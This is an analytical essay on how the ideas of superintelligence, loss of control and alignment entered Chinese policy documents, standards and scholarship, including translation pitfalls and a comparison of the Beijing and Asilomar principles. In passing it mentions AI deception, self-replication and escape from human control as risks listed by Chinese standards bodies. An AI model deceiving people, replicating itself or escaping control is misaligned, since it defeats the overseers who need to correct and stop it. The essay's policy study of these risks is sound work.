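# How the Language of Superintelligence, Loss of Control and Alignment Entered Chinese Official and Scientific Documents

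## Which Chinese words and which kinds of documents are at issue?

The ideas of superintelligence, loss of control and alignment come from a debate that philosophers and computer scientists first held largely in English about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might go wrong. Between 2017 and 2025, these ideas appeared in Chinese state plans, ethics principles, technical standards, diplomatic texts and scientific papers. In July 2026, Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" about AI in a public speech.

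Foreign readers disagree about what this language means in Chinese documents. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan found growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials had come to share Western worries about catastrophic risk. The China Media Project, in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), warned that Chinese talk of "AI safety" puts the political security of the regime first. Readers disagree partly over how to translate a single Chinese word, and partly because they read different kinds of documents.

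### The three ideas

Superintelligence (超级智能, *chaoji zhineng*) means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, which is a lower threshold. The two common Chinese terms for AGI are 通用人工智能, a literal translation, and 强人工智能, "strong AI". The second often also implies consciousness, so a Chinese author who calls strong AI impossible may be denying only that machines will ever be conscious.

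Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that an AI system no longer acts as people intend, or that people can no longer supervise and stop it. This definition follows Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which found no earlier Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI.

Alignment (对齐, *duiqi*) means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Outside AI, 对齐 means lining up text on a page or parts in a machine. The fuller form, 价值对齐 or "value alignment", does not specify whose values.

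### Words that shift in translation

English separates safety from security. In AI work "safety" usually means preventing accidents and unwanted behaviour by the system itself, while "security" means keeping out attackers or protecting a state. Chinese has one word for both, 安全 (*anquan*), and the translator has to choose. In May 2024 TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft standard for chatbots and other generative AI. Its authors gave the English title as "Basic security requirements". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, turned the same title into *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), explaining in a note that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage. Yet CSET's own summary describes a standard aimed mostly at stopping AI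 from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Neither English word would lead a stranger to expect that. (Nor would either suggest that the draft also has companies assess whether their supply of chips will continue.)

The English versions of two texts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translate the same word, 安全性, differently. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) aims to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) lists "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". The ministry's Chinese text of 2023, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, and the Chinese copy of the 2025 plan posted by the newsletter Sinocism both use the same four nouns in the same order: 安全性, 可靠性, 可控性 and 公平性. Someone working from the English alone could mistakenly report that Beijing had moved from security to safety in two years.

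The English version of the 2023 text also refers to aligning AI development with "humanity's common values". The Chinese verb there is 符合, "to conform to", and 对齐 does not occur. An English keyword search would therefore wrongly date the arrival of alignment in Chinese diplomacy to October 2023.

Some translators, including Sheehan, write "safety/security" where the meaning of 安全 is unclear. Ding does the same in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* when translating the title of a report by a state research institute. This marks the ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. The dangers that a document lists under the word are a better guide. The China Media Project examined the final generative AI standard, in force since November 2025, which lists 31 risks with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Sheehan examined a July 2024 decision of the Party's Central Committee,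 in which a clause on AI 安全 follows food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage about public safety. He is confident that the clause does not refer to what chatbots may say. Both readings are sound for their own documents, but neither document represents "the Chinese view" as a whole.

可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", has a different defect, which is that it doesn't specify who does the controlling. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology as possible meanings. The word could also mean human oversight of a machine. In discussions of China's digital currency, according to DigiChina's *‘Controllable Anonymity’ or ‘Managed Anonymity’ (可控匿名) and China’s Digital Yuan* (2022), it connotes control by a central authority rather than by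 the individual user. The same entry notes that the 2019 draft of China's rules for cybersecurity reviews used "secure and controllable" (安全可控), which the final 2020 text replaced with "supply chain security". The change strongly suggests that the drafters had meant supply chain security by the earlier phrase.

The related slogan 自主可控, "indigenous and controllable", belongs to industrial policy. It describes technology that China can make and maintain without depending on foreign suppliers. According to Brookings' *China as a cyber great power*, Xi has also argued that China should adopt only foreign technology that is "controllable". Senior leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the phrase alone is no reason to think they are referring to AI escaping human control. Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign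 control. The longer formula 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control", is better evidence of concern about losing control of AI, because it specifies that humans must be in control. The 2023 initiative contains both expressions, in separate passages.

失控 ("loss of control") is an everyday word that Chinese speakers also use for a car with failed brakes, a rumour, a crowd or a temper. Its meaning can change even within a single document about AI. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures from September 2025, covers both the loss of human control over advanced systems and the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In the second case, the fear is that terrorists will learn from an AI model that does exactly what they ask, as Sheehan and Singer explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).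 Counting occurrences of 失控 is therefore of little use unless someone checks what is out of control in each case and who has lost control of it.

### Which documents carry authority

Foreign analysts have long sorted Chinese texts by rank. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a scheme by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, that divides Chinese media into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative sources. Such schemes rest on an old idea, which Miller sets out in *Valedictory*, that a regime that controls its media uses them as an instrument of policy, so an analyst can infer a text's purpose from its content. But she adds that some items get only a light edit, while the paramount leader himself may review others.

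For AI the order runs roughly as follows, from the most authoritative to the least.

| Kind of document | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Party Centre decisions and official summaries (readouts) of Politburo meetings | Top leaders have approved a phrase and want officials to notice it | What exactly they mean by it, or what they said in the room |
| Plans of the State Council, China's cabinet | What the government has told ministries to work on | Whether a passing phrase mattered to anyone, or whether work followed |
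| Rules from ministries and regulators | Which harms an agency will police | The views of the leadership or of rival agencies |
| TC260 standards and guides | How experts close to the internet regulator see a risk, and which rules may come next | A settled position of the state |
| White papers from state institutes | Which ideas circulate near the ministries | Whether any ministry agrees |
| Academic papers | What Chinese researchers know, argue and cite | Policy of any kind |
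| Scientists' personal statements | What one expert believes and tells the public | Whether officials are listening |

The highest-level texts are short and vague. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* describes Party documents as often light on detail and says they also serve other ends, such as raising a leader's standing or advertising the Party's achievements. The July 2024 decision gave AI 安全 one clause. In the official English, China is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like a plan for regulators. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, counts documents from the kind of meeting that issued this decision among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks, which is right as far as priorities go. Similarly, CSIS treats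 the topics of the Politburo's "collective study sessions", where an expert lectures the top leaders, as a possible signal of what they consider important, but outsiders see only a summary.

For lower-ranking documents, the issuing body matters more than the tone. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included human control of AI. Sheehan classes them as soft law from a single ministry, which does not necessarily reflect what Party leaders believed. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and much of AI. Its Framework 2.0 drew on experts from laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect it to inform technical standards and perhaps regulations.

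Higher-level documents can also omit ideas that appeared in lower-level ones. A TC260 technical document of February 2024 advised companies to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication by AI. Ng reports that the committee then began turning that document into a more authoritative national standard, but the first draft, in May, did not specify those risks.

White papers can acknowledge an idea while playing it down. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

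Who wrote a paper or gave a speech may matter more than what kind of document it is. Sheehan gives weight to a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI partly because one of its authors, the computer scientist Gao Wen, has led a Politburo study session on AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that many of the speeches in which Chinese scientists voiced alarm were given in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and were not promoted abroad, in response to a common suspicion that the alarm is meant for foreigners. The speeches are therefore decent evidence about domestic debate, though they don't show whether any official was influenced.

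### Four degrees of entry

An idea can "enter" Chinese documents in four ways. A document may mention the term, define it, list it as a risk, or require a company or agency to act on it. These need not happen in that order. For example, TC260 listed loss of control in its risk catalogue before the Tsinghua glossary defined it.

Chinese standards use 应 ("shall") for requirements and 宜 ("should") for recommendations, and CSET's translation keeps the difference. For example, under the May 2024 draft, a company shall not collect training data from a source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", and it should publish summary information on the intellectual property in its training data.

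A document's rank is a poor guide to how far these terms have entered official use. China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. That law ranks near the top of the legal order, but AI Safety in China interprets the passage as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligation for developers. The draft standard from TC260 ranks far lower but repeatedly uses "shall". National standards of this type are formally voluntary. In practice, a company must file its model with the CAC before launch, and the China Media Project notes that the model has to meet the regulator's standards to pass.

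### How to tell where an idea came from

A diffusion channel is a route by which an idea passes from one community to another, such as a translated book, a joint meeting or a researcher who returns from abroad. Four kinds of evidence can support a claim that an idea passed through a particular channel: a citation, unusual wording that both communities share, dates showing that the idea appeared in the source community first, and a person who was present in both communities.

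DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) translates a Chinese text that traces public unease about AI from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, in 1942, to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2017. References like these show that the Chinese writers knew the foreign debate, but not whether they took an argument from it. The higher official documents seldom cite anything.

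Unusual wording can fill part of that gap. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) breaks finished regulations into their terms and traces each term back in time. "Algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) was distinctive enough for him to establish when and in what context Chinese state media first used it. He traced "deep synthesis" (深度合成), the official name for AI-generated media and a rare term even in China, to Chinese technology companies that had nudged regulators away from the more sinister "deepfakes". An unusual term may therefore point to a domestic source. By this test, 对齐 is a promising marker because its use in AI copies a peculiar English usage, while 可控 and 失控 are poor ones because any official might use them without having read any foreign work on AI.

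Dates and people need to be taken together, and October 2023 shows why. That month two prominent Chinese scholars, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy expert Xue Lan, joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper warning that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. In the same month Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, with its clause on keeping AI under human control. Xue also chaired the science ministry's expert committee, so there was even a person at both ends. It looks like a channel. But the clause, as Sheehan points out, echoes the ethical norms that Xue's own committee had issued in September 2021, two years before the paper. The paper cannot be where the wording came from. (Earlier contacts with foreign colleagues might be, but that would need evidence of its own.)

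A date can therefore rule out a source, but it is much weaker evidence that one document borrowed from another, because writers in China and abroad may have been reacting to the same event. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted discussion of AI risk in both places at once, so similar sentences from 2023 may have been written independently. Documents are also published some time after they are drafted, more than a year later for the generative AI standard.

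A word may also have been in use before it first appeared in public. Miller describes a parallel system of "internal" (内部) publications, closed to the general public and less censored than the open press, which historically included translations of foreign books and news. One of them, *Reference News*, had a larger circulation in the 1970s than the *People's Daily*. If a foreign idea about AI reached officials through such publications, the public record may not show it.

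## What did state plans and ethics principles say about control and superintelligence before 2023?

The earliest relevant state text, the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划), is an economic strategy with little on the dangers of AI. The State Council dated it 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, the date given in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan aimed for China to match the world's best by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of it assigns research topics, industries and infrastructure.

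### Controllable development, 2017 and 2018

可控 ("controllable") occurs three times in the 2017 plan. In the opening survey, the State Council undertakes to ensure AI's 安全、可靠、可控发展, "safe, reliable and controllable development". A passage on research wants AI to be 安全可控, "safe and controllable", in its applications, and in the same sentence wants China to seize the technological high ground. The section on supervision calls for keeping AI's development 安全可控范围内, "within a safe and controllable range". Two of the three phrases are therefore about the development of AI, meaning the course that a technology and an industry take, and the other is about its use. The implied controller is the government. None of them concerns a machine that resists its operators. (The industrial slogan 自主可控, "indigenous and controllable", does not occur at all, although the State Council admits to large gaps in high-end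 chips and basic software.)

The dangers named alongside these phrases fit that reading. Just before the first phrase, the State Council warns that AI may change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. In the section on supervision, it says officials should concentrate on the effect on jobs in the near term (近期) and on social ethics in the long term (远期). In the English-language debate about AI, "long-term risk" usually means superintelligence or human extinction, so a foreign reader who knows only that the plan mentions long-term risks would probably assume it means those.

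In a passage on global governance, the State Council's plan calls for research on 机器人异化, roughly "robot alienation", as a major problem common to all countries. 异化 is the standard Chinese translation of Marx's "alienation", in which something people have made comes to confront them as a foreign power, but it can also simply mean becoming different or abnormal. If the plan uses the Marxist sense, this is the closest it comes to loss of control, and the source may be Marxist vocabulary as easily as foreign writing on AI. The plan mentions the phrase only as a research topic and does not define it, and the phrase does not recur in the ethics texts of 2019 and 2021.

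Elsewhere the plan treats surpassing human abilities as a goal. It asks researchers to develop "hybrid augmented intelligence" (混合增强智能), which combines human and machine, with learning and thinking 接近或超过人类智能水平, "close to or above the level of human intelligence". It also asks for "superhuman perception" (超人感知). The State Council wanted this performance from systems that still involved people, since the related list of topics includes keeping a "human in the loop" (人在回路).

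The Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen officials, held a study session on AI in October 2018, at which the computer scientist Gao Wen lectured. *Analysis and Strategy of AI Ethical Problems* (Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu, 2021) reproduces Xi's remarks on risk at the session. He called for studying and guarding against the potential risks of AI's development, for protecting the people's interests and national security, and for 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控, "ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". The State Council's 2017 plan had used the same three adjectives in the same order, but to describe AI's development rather than AI itself. This difference of one noun is weak evidence of a change in meaning.

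The session raised the slogan's standing, since it now came from the Party leader, but added nothing to its content. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, judges in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* that the 2018 statements were vaguer than those of the next Politburo session on AI, in April 2025, which mentioned technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. In the same issue, Concordia AI interprets the slogan's use in a 2025 essay by China's minister of state security as a sign of concern about loss of control. But when the State Council used the same words in 2017, they followed a list of worries about jobs, privacy and diplomacy.

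### The Beijing AI Principles

Seven months after the session, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by the science ministry, published a text that mentioned superintelligence. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* consist of 15 short articles, seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Their Chinese title is 人工智能北京共识, the "Beijing Consensus on AI". Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting.

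The Beijing AI Principles are dated 25 May 2019, and the institutions unveiled them that Saturday, according to Xinhua's report in China Daily, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019). A reprint published that October in a German data protection journal, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), is the source of a different date, 28 May, but the earlier date is safer. The reprint also replaces "community of common destiny" with "human community with a shared future". Both are official English versions of 人类命运共同体, one of Xi's diplomatic slogans, so the principles used state vocabulary as well as the vocabulary of AI ethics.

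The endorsers were Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Automation and Computing Technology) and an industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) lists the three companies as individual endorsers, but according to China Daily they took part through the alliance, which is a weaker commitment.

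TechNode points out that the State Council neither wrote nor endorsed the principles, but infers from the science ministry's backing of BAAI that the ministry "very likely" approved them. This sensible guess supports the claim that the ministry tolerated the text, and perhaps welcomed it, but not that the ministry held the views in it. TechNode's description of the principles as the first such declaration from China's public sector is true only if it means a full set. Zhang, Zhang and Tan record that a state standards institute had already proposed two ethical principles, on human interests and on responsibility, in a January 2018 white paper.

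In its article headed "Control Risks", the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence asks developers to keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability of AI systems" to protect the data, the system itself and the environment in which it operates. Controllability is one of four engineering qualities in that list, and the article does not say that a human must be able to overrule or stop the system. The closest provision is in a separate article on informed consent, which calls for ways to revoke data and services when something unexpected happens. The Academy applied the idea of controllability to AI systems, whereas the State Council had applied it in 2017 to the course of AI development.

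Superintelligence appears in the last of the 15 articles, "Long-term Planning", which encourages continuous research on the "potential risks of Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". The article adds that "strategic designs" should be considered so that AI will always benefit society and nature. On the scale of mention, definition, listed risk and requirement, this is the third level, because the article treats superintelligence as a source of risk that deserves study. It does not define superintelligence, specify the risks or call for limits on building it.

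"Augmented intelligence", the first item on that list, usually means AI that strengthens human thinking, and few people outside China would group it with AGI and superintelligence. But the 2017 plan called for hybrid augmented intelligence that would equal or surpass the human level. If the drafters had that in mind, they listed a State Council goal among the things whose risks need study.

It is uncertain which Chinese term this article uses for "Superintelligence", though 超级智能 is the usual one. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp (2019) worked from the Chinese original and noticed no significant difference from the English apart from some mistranslations, but the blog's notes summarize this article only as "Long-term planning". The notes also list "Human-AI alignment" as a theme, although the official English says only that AI should "conform to human values". An English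 summary of the 2023 diplomatic text made the same substitution.

Zeng's influence shows in the text as well as in the credits. The article on cooperation refers to a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" between humans and AI, and Zeng used nearly the same phrase when he spoke to Xinhua about the release. He also remained concerned about superintelligence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, collects later statements in which Zeng warned that AI could cause human extinction. So there is little reason to think the long-term article was copied in just to make the list look complete. At the time, though, it attracted little notice. Xinhua's English report covers the articles on human benefit, privacy, diversity and jobs but omits AGI and superintelligence. TechNode, however, singled them out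 as a reason to prefer the Beijing text to the principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had issued a few days before.

### How close is the text to the Asilomar principles?

The obvious foreign comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 that came out of a conference on beneficial AI that year. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, calls them one of the earliest and most influential sets of their kind.

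| Subject | Asilomar, 2017 | Beijing, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | Goals and behaviour must "align with human values" throughout operation | Research and development should "conform to human values" |
| Control | Humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" | Developers keep improving "controllability" |
| Racing | Teams cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | Cooperation should "avoid malicious AI race" |
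| Superintelligence | Only for widely shared ideals and all humanity, "rather than one state or organization" | Encourage research on its potential risks |
| Catastrophe | "Catastrophic or existential risks" need planning and mitigation | No mention |
| Self-improving AI | Strict safety and control measures | No mention |
| Nature | No mention | AI should benefit "society and nature" |

The Beijing and Asilomar principles both begin with current research practice and close with a section on the long term that ends on superintelligence. Both call for AI that fits human values and express concern about an AI race. The Beijing text also repeats Asilomar's references to human dignity, freedom and rights.

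The Beijing drafters may have taken these things from Asilomar, and two of the four kinds of evidence for a channel are strong. Asilomar came first, and Zeng knew the foreign texts, because he had started a project called Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles that, according to TechNode, collects such statements from around the world. He had very probably read the Asilomar principles, which are among the best known in his field.

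The remaining evidence is weaker. The Beijing text contains no citation, and the shared wording does not identify a single source, because "superintelligence" and "AGI" were common terms among people who worked on AI ethics by 2019. TechNode's timeline of earlier statements includes the OpenAI Charter, a document about AGI that the American company published in English and Chinese in April 2018. A drafter could have picked up concerns about races and AGI from either the Charter or Asilomar. Asilomar's more distinctive phrases, such as "recursive self-improvement" (an AI system repeatedly improving itself), do not appear in the Beijing text.

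The two texts also ask for different things. The Asilomar principles set a condition on building superintelligence and named existential risk, while the Beijing principles called for research. The Beijing committee weakened the strongest clauses and added augmented intelligence, which is more likely if it was writing its own document in a genre it knew well than if it was simply copying. The similarity therefore supports the claim that the idea reached the Beijing drafters from an international discussion in which Asilomar was prominent, but does not show that they worked directly from the Asilomar text.

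A Chinese translation of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, hosted alongside the English by the computer science department of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does not always match the original in meaning. In it "superintelligence" is 超级智能 and "human control" is 人类控制, but "value alignment" is 价值归属, roughly "value belonging". The later Chinese term for alignment, 对齐, does not appear. The first principle rejects "undirected intelligence", which the translator turned into the more alarming 不受(人类)控制的智能, "intelligence not under (human) control".

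Another principle lost its meaning in translation. The English version warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", meaning that nobody should assume AI will stop at some ceiling. The Chinese version advises against 过高假设, "excessively high assumptions", about that ceiling. Someone who read only the Chinese could take this as advice against overrating AI, which is close to the opposite of what the signatories meant. Zeng and his colleagues published in English and hardly needed a translation, but other Chinese readers may have. The ideas in a foreign document were therefore not always preserved when it circulated in Chinese.

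### The national committee's version, June 2019

On 17 June 2019, a little over three weeks after the Beijing release, the science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue Lan, issued its Governance Principles for New Generation AI (新一代人工智能治理原则). In 2017 the State Council had ordered the creation of an office to carry out its plan, and that office set up the committee. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, describes its members as experts on AI and public policy from universities and research institutions. They gathered suggestions online, held repeated discussions and consulted various parties before settling on eight principles.

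The fifth principle is titled 安全可控, which DigiChina's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* translates as "Secure/safe and controllable". Under it, AI systems should keep improving their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability (可控性), and gradually become open to audit, supervision and tracing. As in the Beijing text, controllability is a property of systems. The committee recommends it to everyone involved in AI but does not explain how to measure it.

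This principle ends with a phrase about forming the capability for AI safety assessment and control (形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力). The same 15 characters appear in the 2017 plan among the State Council's goals for 2025. The committee was reusing the words of the State Council, to which it answered, so no foreign source is needed to explain this part of the control vocabulary.

The committee ends the eighth principle, on "agile governance" (keeping rules in step with the technology), by calling for continued research and forecasting on the potential risks of 未来更高级人工智能, "more advanced AI in the future", to ensure that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. The phrase is "higher level of AI in the future" in the English version that the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) took from China Daily, and "increasingly advanced AI" in DigiChina's translation.

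This sentence is nearly the same as the Beijing article on long-term planning. Both call for continuous research into potential risks, and both end with AI that is always beneficial. The Beijing article names augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, whereas the national committee uses only a comparative adjective. The committee is also a little firmer about the research, asking people to carry it out where the Beijing article only encourages it. The resemblance and the short interval between the two documents make a common origin likely, but they do not show which was drafted first. The national committee consulted on its text before publishing it, so the Beijing drafters could have seen an early version, or the committee could just as easily have seen theirs.

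The Ministry of Foreign Affairs reused several of the domestic committee's 2019 phrases in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a diplomatic proposal for foreign audiences. The words about a beneficial direction are almost unchanged. The goal of enhancing humanity's common well-being and the premise of safeguarding social security (社会安全) and human rights and interests both come from the first of the 2019 principles.

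### The right to stop a system, 2021

The same committee published its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (新一代人工智能伦理规范) on 25 September 2021. The committee wrote in the preamble that the norms were meant to carry out the 2017 plan and spell out the 2019 principles in detail.

The fourth of the six basic norms in Article 3 of the original text, 确保可控可信 ("ensure controllability and trustworthiness"), already ends with 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". Chinese diplomats adopted this wording in 2023, and Xi used it in July 2026. The Chinese plans and principles of 2017 to 2019 had not named humans as the controller.

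The norm gives humans (人类) full power to make their own decisions and then three rights:

- to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides;
- to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time;
- to halt the operation of an AI system at any time (随时中止人工智能系统的运行).

The verb in the third right, 中止, usually means "suspend" in Chinese legal drafting, which has a separate word, 终止, for ending something permanently. Who may suspend a system is a more important question. The first two rights make sense for an individual customer, but the third cannot belong to every customer, since one user of a chatbot can hardly have the power to switch it off for everyone else. The committee gave all three rights to "humans" in general, without dividing them among different groups.

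Later articles partly clarify this. Under Article 16, suppliers must give users simple ways to choose or leave an AI mode. Under Article 17, they must monitor their systems, prepare emergency mechanisms and be ready to help "relevant parties" (相关主体) intervene "in accordance with laws and regulations" (依法依规). A relevant party could be a company or an authority. Article 12 again treats controllability as a property of algorithms and adds that systems should gradually become verifiable and predictable. No article calls for developers to build a means of shutdown or to test whether one works.

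The science ministry's introduction to the norms lists privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as the public concerns that the drafters had considered. In the norms, the right to halt a system appears next to the right to refuse a service. The right to halt looks mainly like protection for people who have to deal with automated systems, though it is broad enough to cover an AI that tries to escape control. The norms do not use 失控 ("loss of control") or any word for AGI, though a TC260 guide from the same year listed loss of control as a risk.

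The norms go further in degree of entry than any earlier document. Article 3 uses 应 ("shall" or "should") for all six basic norms and applies them to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. This is phrased as a requirement, but the ministry introduces the text as ethical guidance, and it contains no penalties. Article 24 merely allows companies, universities and local authorities to write more specific rules based on it.

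### Does superintelligence really appear only in the institute's text?

A search of the originals confirms the finding, with exceptions that need explaining. The table gives the nearest phrases in each text.

| Text | Control: phrase and degree | AI at or above human level: phrase and degree |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, July 2017 | 安全、可靠、可控发展; mentioned as an aim | 接近或超过人类智能水平; a research goal |
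| Xi at the Politburo session, October 2018 | 安全、可靠、可控; mentioned as an aim | None in the passage on risk |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | "controllability"; recommended to developers | "AGI" and "Superintelligence"; listed as sources of risk |
| Governance Principles, June 2019 | 可控性; recommended to all parties | 未来更高级人工智能; listed as a source of risk |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | 始终处于人类控制之下; a norm without penalties | None |

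The characters 超级智能 occur once in a state document, the 2017 plan, which lists 大规模超级智能计算支撑环境 among the platforms to build, next to a supercomputing centre for AI. The phrase divides as "super" plus "intelligent computing", so it means a large computing facility. A keyword search that counted it would wrongly date the first appearance of superintelligence in Chinese state policy to 2017. The plan also mentions 通用人工智能, "artificial general intelligence", once, in a list of theoretical topics that includes data-driven mathematical models of it. AGI thus entered state planning in 2017 as a topic for Chinese scientists to work on, without any warning.

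The serious exception is the phrase 更高级人工智能 ("more advanced artificial intelligence") in the 2019 principles. With it, the committee acknowledged that future systems may bring risks that present ones do not, without naming superintelligence. We can't tell how advanced a system the committee had in mind, since the phrase would cover superintelligence but also a better driverless car. The committee's 2021 norms used stronger language about human control but dropped the reference to future AI, so the demand for human control cannot have depended on an expectation of superintelligence, at least in public.

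None of the official texts explains why the word is left out, but there are several possible explanations. An article by Zhang, Zhang and Tan, published within weeks of the norms, suggests one. They argue that AI is still at the stage of "weak AI" (弱人工智能). They use the philosopher James Moor's four classes of machine, which range from those whose actions merely have ethical effects to full ethical agents with something like free will. They conclude that, because today's AI has no free will, governance should deal with the lower three classes and treat AI as a tool (工具), never as a subject that bears responsibility. Their ten examples of ethical risk include unfair algorithms, job losses and AI weapons, but not escape from human control.

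This shows how respected scientists close to policy could regard superintelligence as outside the subject. Two of the three authors worked at the Institute of Automation, which had endorsed the Beijing principles, so they had been exposed to the idea. Their argument is open to objection, because the usual worry about superintelligence is what a very capable system does, and such a system could do harm without free will. Their view also does not explain everything, because the 2019 committee did look ahead to more advanced AI. It fits better with the 2021 norms, under which people should recognise both the potential and the limits of AI, stay close to reality (不脱离实际) and neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks.

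A second explanation is that the Beijing text addressed foreigners. Zeng told Xinhua that it expressed a willingness to open a dialogue with international society, and greentfrapp took the official English version as a sign of an international audience. Foreign readers of AI ethics in 2019 would have expected a mention of superintelligence, which may have encouraged Zeng's drafters to include it. But this cannot explain why the national committee left it out, because China Daily also published the committee's principles in English on the day of their release.

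The difference in standing between the two bodies explains more. A research institute with a committed lead drafter could easily put a contested idea into its principles. The national committee spoke for a ministry's policy process and needed wording that many parties would accept, some of whom probably thought superintelligence a fantasy. "More advanced AI in the future" is the kind of phrase one would expect from that process, since both a sceptic and a worried scientist could agree to it. This is an inference from the wording and the procedure. Drafts from the spring of 2019 would confirm it if they still contained the three terms, and refute it if the terms were absent from the start.

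## What did Chinese scholars write about AI escaping control before ChatGPT?

Liu Yidong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had been writing about technology beyond human control for twenty years by the time the national committee mentioned "more advanced AI in the future". In 1999 he introduced the concept of 致毁知识, roughly "ruinous knowledge". In 2002 he published a two-part article on 科学技术知识增长的失控, the "loss of control of the growth of scientific and technological knowledge". The term 失控 ("loss of control") was therefore in the title of a Chinese work on dangerous technology long before it appeared in any AI standard, though Liu applied it to the growth of knowledge rather than to any particular machine.

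### Liu Yidong's argument

Liu restated his case in *Huge Scientific Risk and Human Security Crisis* (2020), which defines ruinous knowledge as the core knowledge behind weapons of mass destruction, or behind anything else that could cause a comparable catastrophe. His examples are nuclear fission, chain reactions, recombinant DNA and gene editing. The discoverer's intentions don't matter; fission qualifies because of the damage an army or a criminal could do with it.

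He starts from four premises:

- The benefits and harms of frontier technology do not cancel out. No amount of nuclear medicine makes up for a nuclear war.
- Knowledge is irreversible. A state can destroy its warheads but not the knowledge of how to build them.
- Knowledge leads to application. Fear of falling behind pushes states to apply the most destructive knowledge in particular.
- Research feeds on itself. Curiosity, rivalry and capital keep it going, and scientists rarely stop while things are going well.

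From these and 26 reasons he cites from the 2002 article, Liu concludes that under the rich countries' model of development, no one can produce safe knowledge while holding back the ruinous kind. He argues that the danger therefore accumulates until a catastrophe becomes certain.

The four premises aren't enough to establish that last step. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and it falls towards zero over longer periods. Liu thinks the yearly chance is rising, which would be worse. But if better defences cut the yearly chance by a tenth each year, from 1%, the total chance of catastrophe would stay below 10% however long people waited. The argument therefore depends on whether defences can outpace the danger, and Liu spends much of the 2020 paper trying to show that they can't.

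Liu lists ten defences he thinks have serious holes, and admits that some of them overlap. He begins with law and ethics, which fail because no set of rules binds every laboratory in the world. American scientists who could not use a "three-parent" baby technique at home used it in Mexico, and a discovery has to be made only once. Personal responsibility fails because people disagree about what it requires. Otto Hahn did responsible research by the standards of his profession when he discovered fission, and Einstein urged the United States to build the bomb because he feared that Germany would build it first. Deterrence fails, according to Liu, because the world has avoided nuclear war largely by luck, and because biological or AI weapons need no scarce materials, so they won't stay in the hands of governments.

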